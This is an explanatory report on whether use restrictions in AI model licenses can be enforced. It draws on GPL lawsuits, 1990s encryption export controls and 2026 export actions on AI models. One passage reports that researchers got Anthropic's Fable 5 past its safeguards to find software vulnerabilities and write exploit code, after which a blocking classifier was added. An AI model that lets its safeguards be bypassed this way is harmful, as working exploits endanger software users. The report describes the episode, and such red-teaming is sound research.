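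People may obey license terms that a court might not enforce, though it is unclear how many do. Henderson and Lemley cite research by the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan showing that people feel they should keep to contracts even when the law wouldn't make them. They add that machine-learning researchers tend to take model terms seriously. This supports the expectation of Contractor and colleagues that licenses deter people without lawsuits, but the people deterred may not be the ones who cause harm. Meta's terms for Llama 3.2 forbid users to circumvent safety measures and make no exception for good-faith research, so they may deter honest safety researchers but not abusers.

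Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures ban harmful uses directly. Lawmakers have sometimes relied on licenses instead, as in California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024. As Henderson and Lemley describe the act, a provider that licenses its system must require the licensee to preserve the system's ability to mark output as AI-generated. If the provider learns that a licensee has disabled that ability, it must revoke the license within 96 hours. That might be hard for a provider that had used the BigScience license, because its grant is irrevocable.

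### The law along the chain

In the example of the three developers and the user, A's best claims are against B, the hobbyist who fine-tuned the model. B took the weights from A's page and agreed to the terms if the page required a click. If B then published the new model without the list of forbidden uses, A could sue for breach of contract. If copyright protects the weights, A could also sue for infringement, because the duty B broke concerns distribution. For the same reason, a court in New York might hold that copyright law preempts the contract claim.

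C, the app developer, got the model from B's page. If the terms were missing there, C never agreed to them. Copyright would help A here, because C would need permission to copy the weights to its server and could get it only on A's terms. Without copyright, C needs no permission, and A has recourse only against B. If B did pass the terms on and C accepted them, C has promised to bind its own users. It is then unclear whether A can enforce a promise that C made to B, which is Mitchell's question.

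The user caused the harm but has the weakest legal connection to A. The model ran on C's server, so the user never copied the weights and didn't infringe any copyright A might have in them. Any contract the user made was with C. A contract claim by C would have a fair chance of surviving preemption because it would concern harassment rather than copying, but C has little reason to pay for a lawsuit when it can close the account.

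The colleague isn't a party to any of these agreements, and the CompVis license doesn't mention a right for victims to sue. Unless a court decided that the license was meant to benefit people like the colleague, the colleague would have to sue under ordinary law, such as defamation or harassment law. That law would apply equally if A had released the model under Apache 2.0.

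## What lawsuits over open-source licenses have achieved

Developers have enforced open-source licenses in court since 2004, mostly copyleft licenses such as the GPL. Those licenses allow any use of the software, so the lawsuits can't settle whether courts would enforce a ban on using software for harassment. They do show how much a developer who gave software away can win from a company that breaks the license terms, and how long that takes.

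### The first cases

Netfilter is the part of Linux that filters network traffic. It runs in more than 15 billion computers, according to *Harald Welte wins European SFS Award* (Rijo, 2026). Router makers were building it into their products by the early 2000s. The GPL requires a company that sells such a router to pass on the license text and either supply the source code or offer it in writing. Harald Welte, who helped lead the project, pursued companies that didn't comply.

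In February 2004, Harald Welte announced in *Out-of-court settlement with Allnet GmbH on GPL'd iptables* that the Netfilter team had settled with Allnet, a German seller of network equipment. People asked why he had used a lawyer instead of just writing to the company. He answered in *netfilter/iptables reached settlement with Allnet GmbH* (2004) that an email ends up with technical support, whose staff probably know about the GPL already, while a lawyer's letter gets the administration's attention. That spring, a Munich court granted him an injunction against another router seller, Sitecom, making him the first person to enforce version 2 of the GPL in a German court.

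The early suits in the United States concerned BusyBox, a set of small command-line tools found in many Linux devices. Two of its developers sued Monsoon Multimedia in New York in September 2007. The company settled within weeks and agreed to publish the source code, appoint a compliance officer and pay an undisclosed sum. In December 2009 one of the two developers and the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free-software projects, sued 14 companies, including Best Buy and Samsung. In 2010 the judge awarded $90,000 in damages against one defendant, Westinghouse Digital Electronics, and ordered it to hand over its remaining infringing televisions. This severe order is weak evidence of what a court would do in a contested case, because Westinghouse had stopped defending itself.

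### Suing for profit

German procedure favors a copyright owner who wants quick results. The owner's lawyer sends the company a warning letter, usually with a declaration to sign. If the company doesn't sign, the owner can ask a court for a preliminary injunction, which the court may grant without hearing the company's side. Signing creates a new contract, which can include penalties and a duty of secrecy that are not in the GPL. The company may then owe a large sum if it ships another product without source code. Meeker's *Patrick McHardy and copyright profiteering* (2017) explains this procedure to warn companies about one developer who used it repeatedly.

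Patrick McHardy once chaired the Netfilter team. Meeker, an open-source licensing lawyer, estimated that he had written well under 0.25% of the code in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. He had reportedly approached more than 50 companies, though she thought most of these approaches were demands rather than lawsuits.

One company, Geniatech Europe, fought McHardy in court. In July 2017 he bought a satellite receiver from it and found neither the source code nor an offer to provide it. By September he had an injunction that forbade the company even to link to a copy of Linux unless it met the GPL's conditions. Welte attended the appeal hearing in Cologne and described it in *Report from the Geniatech vs. McHardy GPL violation court hearing* (2018). The judges didn't doubt that Geniatech had broken the license. But they thought that McHardy could object only to the use of code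 he had written or edited himself, and that he hadn't shown which code that was. During a break he gave up the injunction, so he had to pay both sides' legal costs. Geniatech also claimed that he had pursued more than 38 cases and collected over €2 million in penalties. The court repeated these figures without checking them.

The Conservancy and the Free Software Foundation published *The Principles of Community-Oriented GPL Enforcement* in 2015, though their rules went back to 2001. *The Importance of Following Community-Oriented Principles in GPL Enforcement Work* (Kühn and Sandler, 2016) says that one reason for publishing them was the discovery of enforcement efforts that broke with custom, and names McHardy's as the most notable. Under the principles, the main aim is to get violators to comply, a lawsuit is a last resort, and enforcers must never put money first or accept payment for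 overlooking a breach.

The principles don't rule out seeking money altogether. They argue that if the only penalty for breaking the GPL were having to follow it, dishonest companies would wait for a complaint before even reading it. Harsher penalties would give companies more reason to comply before they are caught, but would also attract people who want the penalties. The Conservancy chose mild enforcement, which brought in little money. As of 2016, it had received no income from GPL enforcement since its 2012 fiscal year, and even before that, settlements usually hadn't covered its staff costs.

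The Linux developers added their own statement in 2017, the *Linux Kernel Enforcement Statement*, whose stated purpose was to "deter unhelpful enforcement actions". Welte and two colleagues sued McHardy in 2020. The settlement, recorded in the District Court of Mannheim's *Court Order* (2022), bars both sides from enforcing rights in Linux or Netfilter software without the consent of a majority of the project's core team. If no majority agrees within two weeks, consent is considered refused. A company that one of them pursues without consent can raise the lack of consent in its defense.

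### Proving which code is yours

Christoph Hellwig, who had written parts of Linux and had the Conservancy's support, lost a lawsuit because of the same problem McHardy had in Cologne. He sued the software company VMware in Hamburg in 2015. VMware had combined Linux code with the closed core of a product for running virtual machines. It published the source of vmklinux, the component that contained the Linux code, but not of the rest. Hellwig argued that the GPL covered the whole combination.

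No court ruled on that argument. The first court dismissed the case because Hellwig had not identified which lines in VMware's product were his, according to *GPL enforcement action in Hellwig v. VMware dismissed, with an appeal expected*. The appeal court agreed in February 2019. In his press release, Hellwig (2019) called the standard of proof extraordinarily high and warned that individual developers would struggle to go to court alone. He also thought the judges had probably lumped him together with McHardy.

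VMware announced that it would remove the Linux code from its product anyway. The Software Freedom Conservancy's *VMware Suit Concludes in Germany* (2019) describes this as a victory, while VMware (2019) attributed the removal to "reasons unrelated to the litigation". Each side had an interest in its own account, and the timing is consistent with both.

A laboratory that trained a model alone would have less trouble than Hellwig did showing what it contributed. If someone merged five models into one, each of the five developers would face a problem similar to his, and it is also uncertain whether anyone owns weights at all.

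### What a breach costs

A Paris court made the largest award in these cases. Entr'Ouvert, a small French company, publishes Lasso, a library that lets people use one login for several online services. Customers could use Lasso under the GPL or buy a commercial license (Meeker, *French Court Issues Damages Award for Violation of GPL*, 2024). The telecom company Orange built Lasso into an identity platform, which it sold to the French state under Orange's own terms (Interoperable Europe, *Entre'Ouvert v/s Orange, or David v/s Goliath*, 2024). The dispute began in 2011.

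The French courts took years to decide whether Entr'Ouvert could sue Orange for infringement or only for breach of contract. In 2019 a Paris court dismissed the case on the ground that breaking the GPL was a matter of contract. The appeal court agreed in 2021, but awarded Entr'Ouvert €150,000 because Orange had unfairly profited from another company's work. France's highest court sent the case back, and on February 14, 2024, after Entr'Ouvert had waited 13 years, the appeal court found infringement. Orange had to pay €860,000: €500,000 in compensation, €150,000 for violating the author's moral rights, €150,000 of its profits and €60,000 in legal costs (DLA Piper, 2024).

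In a similar German case, a university had put a program on its servers without following the GPL. In 2017 the appeal court in Hamm confirmed that this infringed copyright but refused damages, partly because the university would have owed no fee if it had complied, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Germany*. Entr'Ouvert's paid license probably helped it on this point, because the license gave its software a price. Most developers who release a model under an OpenRAIL license are closer to the position of the plaintiff in Hamm, but a developer that also sells a commercial license for the same model could try Entr'Ouvert's argument.

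### A chess program and its weights

Stockfish is an open-source chess program that evaluates positions with a small neural network. In 2021 the German company ChessBase began selling Fat Fritz 2. The *Statement on Fat Fritz 2* by Stockfish's developers describes it as Stockfish with a few altered lines and new network weights, which ChessBase considered proprietary. Buyers received neither the source code nor the text of Stockfish's license, the GPL.

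Stockfish's developers terminated ChessBase's license and, when the company kept selling products based on Stockfish, sued in Munich in July 2021. A year later, the judge confirmed at a hearing that the developers had been entitled to terminate the license, as Doggers reports in *Chessbase, Stockfish Reach Settlement Over License Violation Claim*. The FSFE (2022), a European free-software group, describes the suit as one of the first over the permanent termination of a license.

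The two sides settled in November 2022, 16 months after the suit began. ChessBase agreed to appoint a compliance officer and to stop distributing Stockfish for a year, after which it would get its license back. If it broke the agreement, it would have to pay the FSFE. According to the Software Freedom Conservancy's *Stockfish* (2022), the Conservancy would also check ChessBase's future source code releases. The developers, whom Stockfish's announcement called "unpaid hobbyists", asked for no money and preferred writing code to litigating.

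ChessBase also promised to release any neural networks it offered for use with Stockfish under the GPL or a compatible license. None of the other cases comes this close to dealing with model weights. But because ChessBase agreed to the term, no court had to decide whether the GPL covered the weights. The term requires the company to share the weights and does not limit what anyone uses them for.

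### A buyer as plaintiff

In all these cases the plaintiff had written some of the software or represented people who had. But in October 2021 the Conservancy sued the television maker Vizio as a customer. The Conservancy had bought a Vizio set in 2018, found GPL software in it, including Linux, and asked for the source code. According to PPC Land, Vizio made six attempts to supply it, all inadequate. The Conservancy argues that the GPL is a contract between Vizio and the developers that gives buyers rights of their own.

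Vizio argued that the GPL is purely a copyright license and moved the case to federal court, which handles copyright disputes. In May 2022 a federal judge disagreed and sent the case back to California's courts, as LWN's *SFC v. Vizio remanded back to California state courts* reports. The ruling is one trial judge's view, but it supports the idea that a license term can be enforced as a contract without copyright law overriding it.

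On December 23, 2025, the state court held that version 2 of the GPL doesn't oblige Vizio to let owners install altered software on their televisions. Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* notes that version 2 may therefore permit locked-down devices like the TiVo recorder. The Conservancy called the ruling irrelevant because it had never demanded that a television keep working after such changes. On February 17, 2026, the court left the main questions to a jury, including whether buyers can enforce the GPL and whether an offer of source code in the television's menu created a separate contract.

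According to *Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice* (Kühn, 2026), the trial was due to start in January 2026, but an older case took precedence. The court rescheduled it for August, but that date passed too. In early December 2026, the Software Freedom Conservancy still listed the case as ongoing, with a trial in "late 2026".

A victory would matter to people whom a model's users have harmed, since they too would be suing over a license they had no part in writing. Their argument would be harder to make, though, because under the GPL's explicit wording anyone who receives the program should be able to get the source code, while a person in a faked picture has received nothing under the model's license.

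### A restriction that a licensee removed

Only one of the major cases involved a limit on what people may do with software. Neo4j, a database company, had offered its main product under the AGPL, a variant of the GPL for software that runs on servers. In May 2018 it added the Commons Clause, which barred anyone who hadn't paid from reselling the software or selling certain support services. The consulting firm PureThink and an allied foundation removed the clause and promoted their version as free and open source. They relied on a paragraph of the AGPL that lets recipients remove "further restrictions" from a program.

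In May 2021 a federal court in California rejected that reading. In a passage quoted in the Open Source Initiative's *User beware*, the court reasoned that the AGPL forbids licensees to add restrictions but lets the owner license its software on any terms. Mitchell (2022) considered this the interesting part of the dispute. The court also temporarily barred PureThink's founder from telling people that they could remove the clause.

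The Software Freedom Conservancy thinks the court got this wrong, and it filed a brief when the case reached the federal appeals court for the western states. The Free Software Foundation (2025), which wrote the AGPL, also filed a brief to correct what it called misstatements by Neo4j about the license. It filed in March 2025, more than six years after Neo4j sued.

The dispute depended on a paragraph that OpenRAIL licenses lack, so hobbyist B could not use PureThink's argument to drop A's restrictions. Neo4j also discovered the breach easily, because PureThink was advertising it.

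### From products to conduct

Nearly all the defendants were companies that shipped a product under their own name, and anyone who examined the product or its packaging could see the breach. McHardy needed only a test purchase. The remedy was also clear: publish the source code, add the missing notices or stop selling.

Compliance with part of a use-restricted license can be checked the same way. A could look for the list of forbidden uses on B's page about as easily as Welte could look for a license text in a router's box. But inspecting a file of weights doesn't reveal whether its owner uses it to draw birthday cards or to harass someone, because the file is identical in both cases.

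Some forbidden conduct leaves evidence outside the file. A company that sells a surveillance system has to find customers, and its advertising may reveal what the system does. A licensor can check even more easily whether a product gives the required credit, as in the dispute over attribution for the Kimi models. Businesses leave most of this evidence, so a licensor would have the best chance against a firm that openly sells a forbidden service and the worst against a private person or government agency that keeps its use secret.

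The remedies carry over less well. Source code is still useful to a television owner who gets it three years late, but a court order doesn't undo harassment that happened three years earlier. The enforcement principles are based on the assumption that most violations are mistakes, and they favor restoring a violator's rights once it corrects the problem. That would suit C if C had only overlooked a notice, but it would make little sense to restore the license after an apology from someone who used the model to hurt people on purpose.

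### Good, evil and human rights

Programmers put moral conditions into licenses well before anyone did so for AI models. Douglas Crockford added the sentence about good and evil to the license for his JSON software in the early 2000s. He later told an audience that he had granted IBM an exemption after its lawyers asked for one because they couldn't vouch for what the company's customers would do. In 2016 the Apache Software Foundation barred its hundreds of open-source projects from including code under this license.

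The programmer Coraline Ada Ehmke tried to be more precise in the Hippocratic License, which she published in 2019. It forbids uses that violate human rights, as defined in the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights. That gives a court more guidance than the word "evil", although lawyers would still have to argue over how a declaration written for states applies to a company.

No court is known to have enforced either license. The JSON license demonstrably made careful organizations ask for permission or stay away. This supports the expectation that corporate lawyers take such clauses seriously, but IBM and Apache were not the kind of users Crockford meant to deter.

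AI model licenses have fared no better in court so far. As of December 5, 2026, no known judgment had enforced a use restriction in one. Two years earlier, Henderson and Lemley had found that no developer had even sued to enforce such a restriction.

### What court records miss

A judgment or settlement could exist without anyone outside the case knowing. Many German dockets are closed to the public, which is why Meeker couldn't count McHardy's cases. The Netfilter team's suit against him stayed confidential for more than a year. The enforcement principles also recommend private settlement, and advise enforcers to offer confidentiality so that companies can fix mistakes without public embarrassment, which means that the mildest and perhaps most successful enforcement leaves the fewest records.

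Court records also omit breaches that nobody pursued. To bring a case, somebody has to notice the violation, own enough of the code to complain, and pay for a lawyer. The Conservancy relies on donations for this and raised about $250,000 in the summer of 2026, partly to employ its first full-time litigator. Welte wrote in 2018 that companies were still breaking the GPL in the same simple ways almost 15 years after the first court cases. He took this as proof that the industry was far from solving the problem. The continued violations may also mean that enforcers reached only a small share of violators. Court records would not show companies that published their source code after reading about Allnet or Westinghouse.

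## Export controls on encryption code and on AI models

Unlike a developer enforcing a license, a government doesn't need rights in software to restrict its export, and it can prosecute people who ignore the rules. The United States restricted the export of encryption software for decades, and in June 2026 it used export law against two AI models.

### Encryption on the Munitions List

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In 1954 the US government put encryption on its Munitions List, alongside weapons, because armies and spies were then almost the only people who used it. Exporters needed a license from the State Department. Banks started wanting strong encryption for money transfers in the 1960s, and by the early 1990s owners of home computers wanted it too, but the government still classed encryption software as military equipment.

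A compromise in 1992 let companies easily export products using two common ciphers if the keys were no longer than 40 bits. American customers could get 128-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are about 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys and about 3 × 10^38 128-bit keys. A computer that tests a billion keys per second would need about 18 minutes to try every 40-bit key and about 10^22 years to try every 128-bit key. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French computer scientist, found the key to a message from a 40-bit browser in eight days, mostly using idle workstations.

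The government got companies to weaken their own products and wrote none of this software itself. Lessig described this kind of indirect regulation.

### PGP leaves the country

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email with strong keys. Other people posted it online, and copies soon turned up abroad. In 1993 federal investigators began looking into whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a license. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

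The investigation couldn't retrieve copies of the program that had already been distributed. For three years it put one developer at risk of prison, and it may have discouraged others from releasing similar programs, although nobody can measure that effect.

Zimmermann's supporters also found a legal way to export the code. The controls covered software, but officials didn't try to stop the export of printed books. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. Two years later PGP's developers printed the source code of a new version, which ran to more than 6,000 pages. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and turned them back into a working program. This took a lot of work, but only a few people had to do it, and everyone else could then copy the program, just as they can copy software once someone has removed a check from it.

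The State Department had already drawn the same line in the case of Phil Karn, an engineer. In 1994 it told him that he could export the textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which had source code printed in the back, but not a floppy disk containing that code. The distinction has some practical basis, since a disk saves the recipient from typing in the code, but typing it in would delay a foreign government by only a few days.

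### Bernstein, Junger and the status of source code

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle along with its source code. The State Department told him he needed a license, and in 1995 he sued. A federal judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, ruled in 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment. In May 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed with Bernstein, by two votes to one, that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The majority found that officials had too much discretion and that applicants had too little recourse to the courts.

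This case is a weak precedent for treating code as speech, though people often cite it as having established that. The panel relied on the fact that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas to one another, and it expressly left open whether machine-readable object code has the same protection. The appeals court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did.

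Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In 1998 a trial judge ruled against him, reasoning that source code is mainly functional. In April 2000 an appeals court reversed that decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court added that judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. The export rules had changed by then, so the court sent the case back without deciding whether the old ones were constitutional.

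### Browsers that stayed weak

While PGP spread, most people used encryption only through their web browser. Netscape's US edition supported 128-bit keys, while its international edition was limited to 40-bit keys for traffic and 512-bit RSA keys for setting up the connection. (RSA needs much longer keys for the same strength, and 512 bits was weak.) Getting the US edition took enough extra trouble that most users ended up with the international one, even in the United States.

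Users abroad could restore full-strength encryption in the international edition of Netscape with Fortify, a free Australian program. But they first had to know that their browser's encryption was weak, and then trust a patch from someone they didn't know.

The controls partly failed and partly worked. Anyone who badly wanted strong encryption could get it within months of PGP's release, but millions of ordinary users had weak encryption for most of the decade. Low demand doesn't fully explain the weak browsers, because Netscape had already built the strong edition and was giving it to Americans. The difference between the editions came from export law.

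Which outcome matters more depends on the purpose of the controls. The foreign armies and criminal groups that officials worried about had good reason to look for PGP. An intelligence agency that wanted to read large amounts of ordinary traffic would have benefited from weak encryption in browsers, but the public record doesn't show how much it learned that way. The weak keys also exposed online shoppers to thieves.

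### The end of the controls and what they left behind

The US government relaxed its export controls on encryption in steps. In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list of civilian goods with possible military uses. Companies could then export 56-bit products if they promised to add, by the end of 1998, a way to recover the keys. In 1999 the Commerce Department dropped that condition. In January 2000 it let companies export ordinary retail products with keys of any length after a review, and let people publish encryption source code after only notifying the government.

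The lawsuits contributed to this, as did the growth of online commerce, the availability of strong foreign software, and complaints from American companies that they were losing sales. It is hard to say how much each factor mattered, since they all grew at the same time.

The weak keys were still in use 15 years after the law ended. When a browser connects to a website, it first agrees with the server on a type of encryption. In March 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK, in which an attacker who controls the network between the browser and the server alters the browser's opening message to request an export-grade RSA key. Many servers still supplied one, and bugs in several browsers made them accept it. The attacker could then break the 512-bit key in several hours with about $100 of rented computing. Scans by the University of Michigan found that more than a third of 14 million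 websites with valid certificates would supply such a key. The websites of the White House and the National Security Agency had been among them.

Logjam, disclosed two months later, used a similar trick against Diffie-Hellman, another method of agreeing on a key. Its discoverers found that 8.4 percent of the million most popular domains were vulnerable, and that 82 percent of vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime number. After a week of computing on that prime, they could break individual connections in about a minute.

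These figures count servers that would have accepted a weak key, and nobody knows how many connections criminals or spies attacked this way. An up-to-date browser and server would normally have chosen strong encryption. Programmers had added the weak modes to satisfy a rule, and hardly anyone had a reason to remove them once the rule was gone. This is a reason to be cautious about mandating any weakness in software that others will build on.

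### The published exclusion and the Diffusion Rule

American export rules generally don't apply to technology or software that is "published", meaning available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting a file on a public website counts as publishing it. Encryption software was the main exception to this exclusion, so the change in 2000 mattered a lot to open-source developers.

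A model's license may also affect whether the exclusion for published material applies. OpenRAIL terms let people redistribute a model, so weights under such a license probably count as published. Weights probably don't count as published if only approved companies may redistribute them.

In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second would need almost four months for that much training. The rule exempted open weights, so a company would have needed permission to place a copy of a closed model on a server in many foreign countries, but not to release the same kind of model to everyone.

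That makes sense for weights that are already public, because a license requirement can't retrieve the copies, but it makes less sense for an unpublished model, whose release a government could still stop if it acted in time.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, saying the rule would have "stifled American innovation". The administration adopted a policy of not enforcing the rule, so it was never tested.

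### Eighteen days in June 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

Then the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had gotten Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite the safeguards. In one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could have access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company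 had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter clearing Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was back online the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more requests for help with ordinary programming.

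No encryption control ever worked this quickly or completely. The weights were on servers that Anthropic controlled or could have switched off, and no copies existed in Europe for volunteers to scan. The government also got a software change that reached every user at once.

It is less clear whether the controls kept anything dangerous from foreigners. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the comparison addresses only what the Amazon researchers extracted from Fable 5. The controls also covered Mythos 5, which by Anthropic's own account was much better at cyberattacks than any other model.

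### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The Commerce Department's letter was an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell one company privately that it needs a license for certain transactions. Just Security notes that the department had sent such letters fairly regularly to sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China, but a letter covering every foreigner was new.

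Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. That regulation does not easily explain why the ban also covered a Canadian programmer.

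The main dispute is over whether anything was exported, since the weights of a hosted model stay on the server. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that letting foreigners use software on a remote server is not an export if they receive no technology or source code. Companies had relied on those opinions for years, and Mayer Brown points out that the department still had them on its website when it sent the letter.

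Congress has been considering a Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access to controlled items. The bill had passed the House by November 2026, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that the department doesn't have this power yet. The bill is reasonable evidence of that, though legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm powers an agency already claims.

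The statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, but the letter doesn't identify that item. Mayer Brown also suggests a narrower reading, in which the department was concerned with what the models can produce and wasn't claiming authority over AI models generally.

The government has a practical argument for controlling access to hosted models as well as the export of weights. A hosted model gives someone who wants working attack code the same help as a private copy, and hosted access is more common. But this argument doesn't show that Congress granted the power to control hosted access.

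Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on June 23. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company wanted the judge to cancel the order and planned to ask for an injunction. The company argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its authority. One week later the government lifted the controls, which left little for an injunction to stop. No ruling is known as of early December 2026, so a future letter could again raise the question of whether the department has this authority.

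### China's draft catalog

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48, a draft revision of the country's catalog of restricted technologies. It would ban the export of 14 technologies and restrict 26 others in AI, biomedicine and solar power, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The ministries requested comments on the draft, and no final version is known as of early December, but a temporary system for registering exports began at once.

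Rong (荣, 2026) reports in a Chinese magazine article, *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, that the draft would restrict any large model that was trained with at least 10^26 operations, has at least two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), or ranks among the world's ten most capable models. The limits would apply to selling the technology abroad, licensing it for use there, or installing an unpublished version on foreign servers. Foreign customers could still use Chinese models through apps and websites.

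The draft excludes technology that has already entered the public domain, for example through open-source release or academic papers. Rong applies this exclusion to particular models. The open versions of Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max would be exempt, even though both models exceed two trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which ranks in the top ten, would also be exempt because its developer published the full weights under the permissive MIT license. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is also over the size limit but gets no exemption because it is closed.

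| Rule | Weights already public | Sending unpublished weights abroad | Foreigners using a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | Exempt | License above 10^26 operations | Not covered |
| US letter to Anthropic, June 2026 (lifted) | None existed | License | License |
| China's draft catalog, October 2026 | Exempt | Restricted above the thresholds | Exempt |

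The exclusion protects models that people have already downloaded, but it doesn't guarantee that developers can publish future ones. On October 22 an account affiliated with Chinese state television reported that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). If developers must register before they publish, the state can intervene before release, the last point at which control can work. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke interprets the draft as a signal that Beijing could stop the flow of open models, though it isn't doing so now.

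This is consistent with what Webster observed two months earlier in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026). President Xi Jinping had called for openness in a July speech on AI, and many people abroad took this as a commitment to open weights. But Xi also called for security and controllability in the speech, and Webster argued that China had not yet decided how to balance these with openness.

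### Washington and Chinese open weights

American officials have the reverse problem, since the models they worry about are coming into the country. An interagency panel approved putting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies on the Entity List, which names organizations that need special permission to receive American goods and technology. Stan (2026) reported in June, in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Zhou (2026) found, in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, that it was still holding off on listing developers of open-weight models in October.

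Listing DeepSeek would make it harder for the company to buy American chips. It wouldn't by itself prevent an American company from running DeepSeek weights it had already downloaded, because the list restricts what goes to DeepSeek.

By November the administration was considering a much milder measure. Reuters reported that it might require American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Airbnb, for instance, uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. Officials hoped the publicity would discourage companies from using Chinese models without the need for a new ban, which might anger industry or Beijing. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also raised the possibility of sanctions against Chinese developers found to have trained their models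 on the output of American ones without permission. As of November 18, the government had neither restricted nor punished these developers.

Airbnb told Reuters that it runs the Chinese models it uses only through approved providers in the United States. The Chinese government can't switch off those copies, just as the US government can't recall PGP. China could withhold later versions, and the harm would depend on how quickly the old ones become obsolete.

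### Weights as speech

If the US government tried to stop an American developer from publishing weights, the developer would probably cite Bernstein and Junger. No court is known to have decided whether weights are speech. Both cases offer only partial support, because the judges protected source code as something people write and read to exchange ideas. An automated process sets a model's weights, and nobody can learn much by reading them. In this respect weights resemble the object code that the Bernstein panel left out of its decision.

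A developer could answer that researchers do communicate by publishing weights, since others study them and build on them. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court treated creating and sharing information as speech, even when the information was a pharmacy's sales data. Doubts about whether weights can be copyrighted don't settle whether publishing them is speech, because copyright requires a human author's creativity and the First Amendment doesn't. People have a right to publish facts that nobody can copyright, such as the boiling point of water.

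Courts might allow limits on publishing an AI model even if they accept that it is speech. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order was aimed at what the program did. A court could do the same with a model that finds security holes. The government would have a harder time defending a system in which officials decide case by case who may publish, with no deadline and little review, because the Bernstein panel faulted the encryption rules for those features.

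Publishing a large AI model as a printed book is impractical, whatever the law allows. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters. At 5,000 numbers to a page, a printed copy would take 320 million pages, compared with about 6,000 for PGP. Developers therefore have to publish such models in electronic form, which the State Department refused to treat like a book.

### Copying a model and running it

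A copy of PGP fit on a floppy disk, and anyone with a home computer could use it. A large AI model is also easy to copy, but running it takes far more hardware. If each of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's parameters takes up one byte, the file is 1.6 terabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer in under four hours. Running the model then requires at least 20 graphics chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or about ten if the parameters are compressed to half a byte each.

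Chips and data centers give governments something to control that they lacked in the 1990s. Chips are physical goods from a few manufacturers, and data centers have owners and addresses. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring overseas data centers that serve companies in countries such as China or Russia to identify their end users. ABC News describes the rule as an attempt to stop Chinese companies from using data centers in third countries to rent the American chips they are not allowed to buy.

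But controls on chips are better suited to limiting training than use. The training run in the earlier example took 10,000 chips and almost four months, while 20 chips are enough to run the finished model for a small group. A country with far too few chips to compete in training could still have plenty to run models that others have published. Ordinary users don't need their own chips, since a hosting company can run the model for thousands of people.

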